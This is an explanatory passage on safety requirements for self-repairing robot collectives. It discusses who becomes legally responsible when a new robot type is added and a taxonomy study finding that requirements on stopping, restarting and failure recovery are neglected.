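Recruiting new robots may also change who is legally responsible for a collective. HMS Networks advises companies to do at least a new risk analysis before adding a new type of machine to an existing system. If the analysis finds new or greater hazards for the whole system, the company using the system becomes its legal manufacturer and must meet the regulation's requirements. Replacing a failed robot with an identical spare may change little, but a collective that recruited a different type of robot by itself could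 alter the system before anyone had done the analysis.

### When the operator loses control

Engineers have to turn these general rules into written requirements for a particular system. In *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026) collected 361 requirements for teams of people and robots from 14 standards, reports and papers, then sorted them into six broad categories and 21 narrower ones.

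One narrow category in the taxonomy, "robot safe mode", includes a protective stop when the operator can no longer command the system. This supports using a permission signal, since the robot must stop without waiting for an order that may never arrive. Another category requires a person to authorise the restart after an emergency stop, which matches the latched stop. One of the standards adds that the restart command must come from outside the shared workspace, so the person giving it is not standing among the robots.

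The taxonomy also includes a requirement that, in a cell with several robots, those not selected for operation remain in a safe state. A self-repairing collective would need this rule for its spares. Otherwise the repair software could select and start a spare while the other robots were halted.

Mavridou and colleagues then tested the categories on another 448 requirements from 19 sources. Only eight concerned a robot's safe mode, four concerned overriding or shutting down a robot, three concerned starting or restarting it, and one concerned recovery from failure. Together these make up 3.6% of the new collection, compared with about 12% of the first. They conclude that specification writers neglect what happens at failure, restart and handover.

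The number of requirements is only a rough measure of attention, because one strict rule about stopping can matter more than 20 about screen layout. Part of the difference may also come from the sources, since the second collection drew on nine papers from a single conference on human-robot interaction and the first relied more on formal standards. Still, a team that copied its requirements from recent research papers could easily end up with none about stopping. For a collective, the team would have to write most of its stop requirements itself, starting with the deadline by which the last robot must halt.
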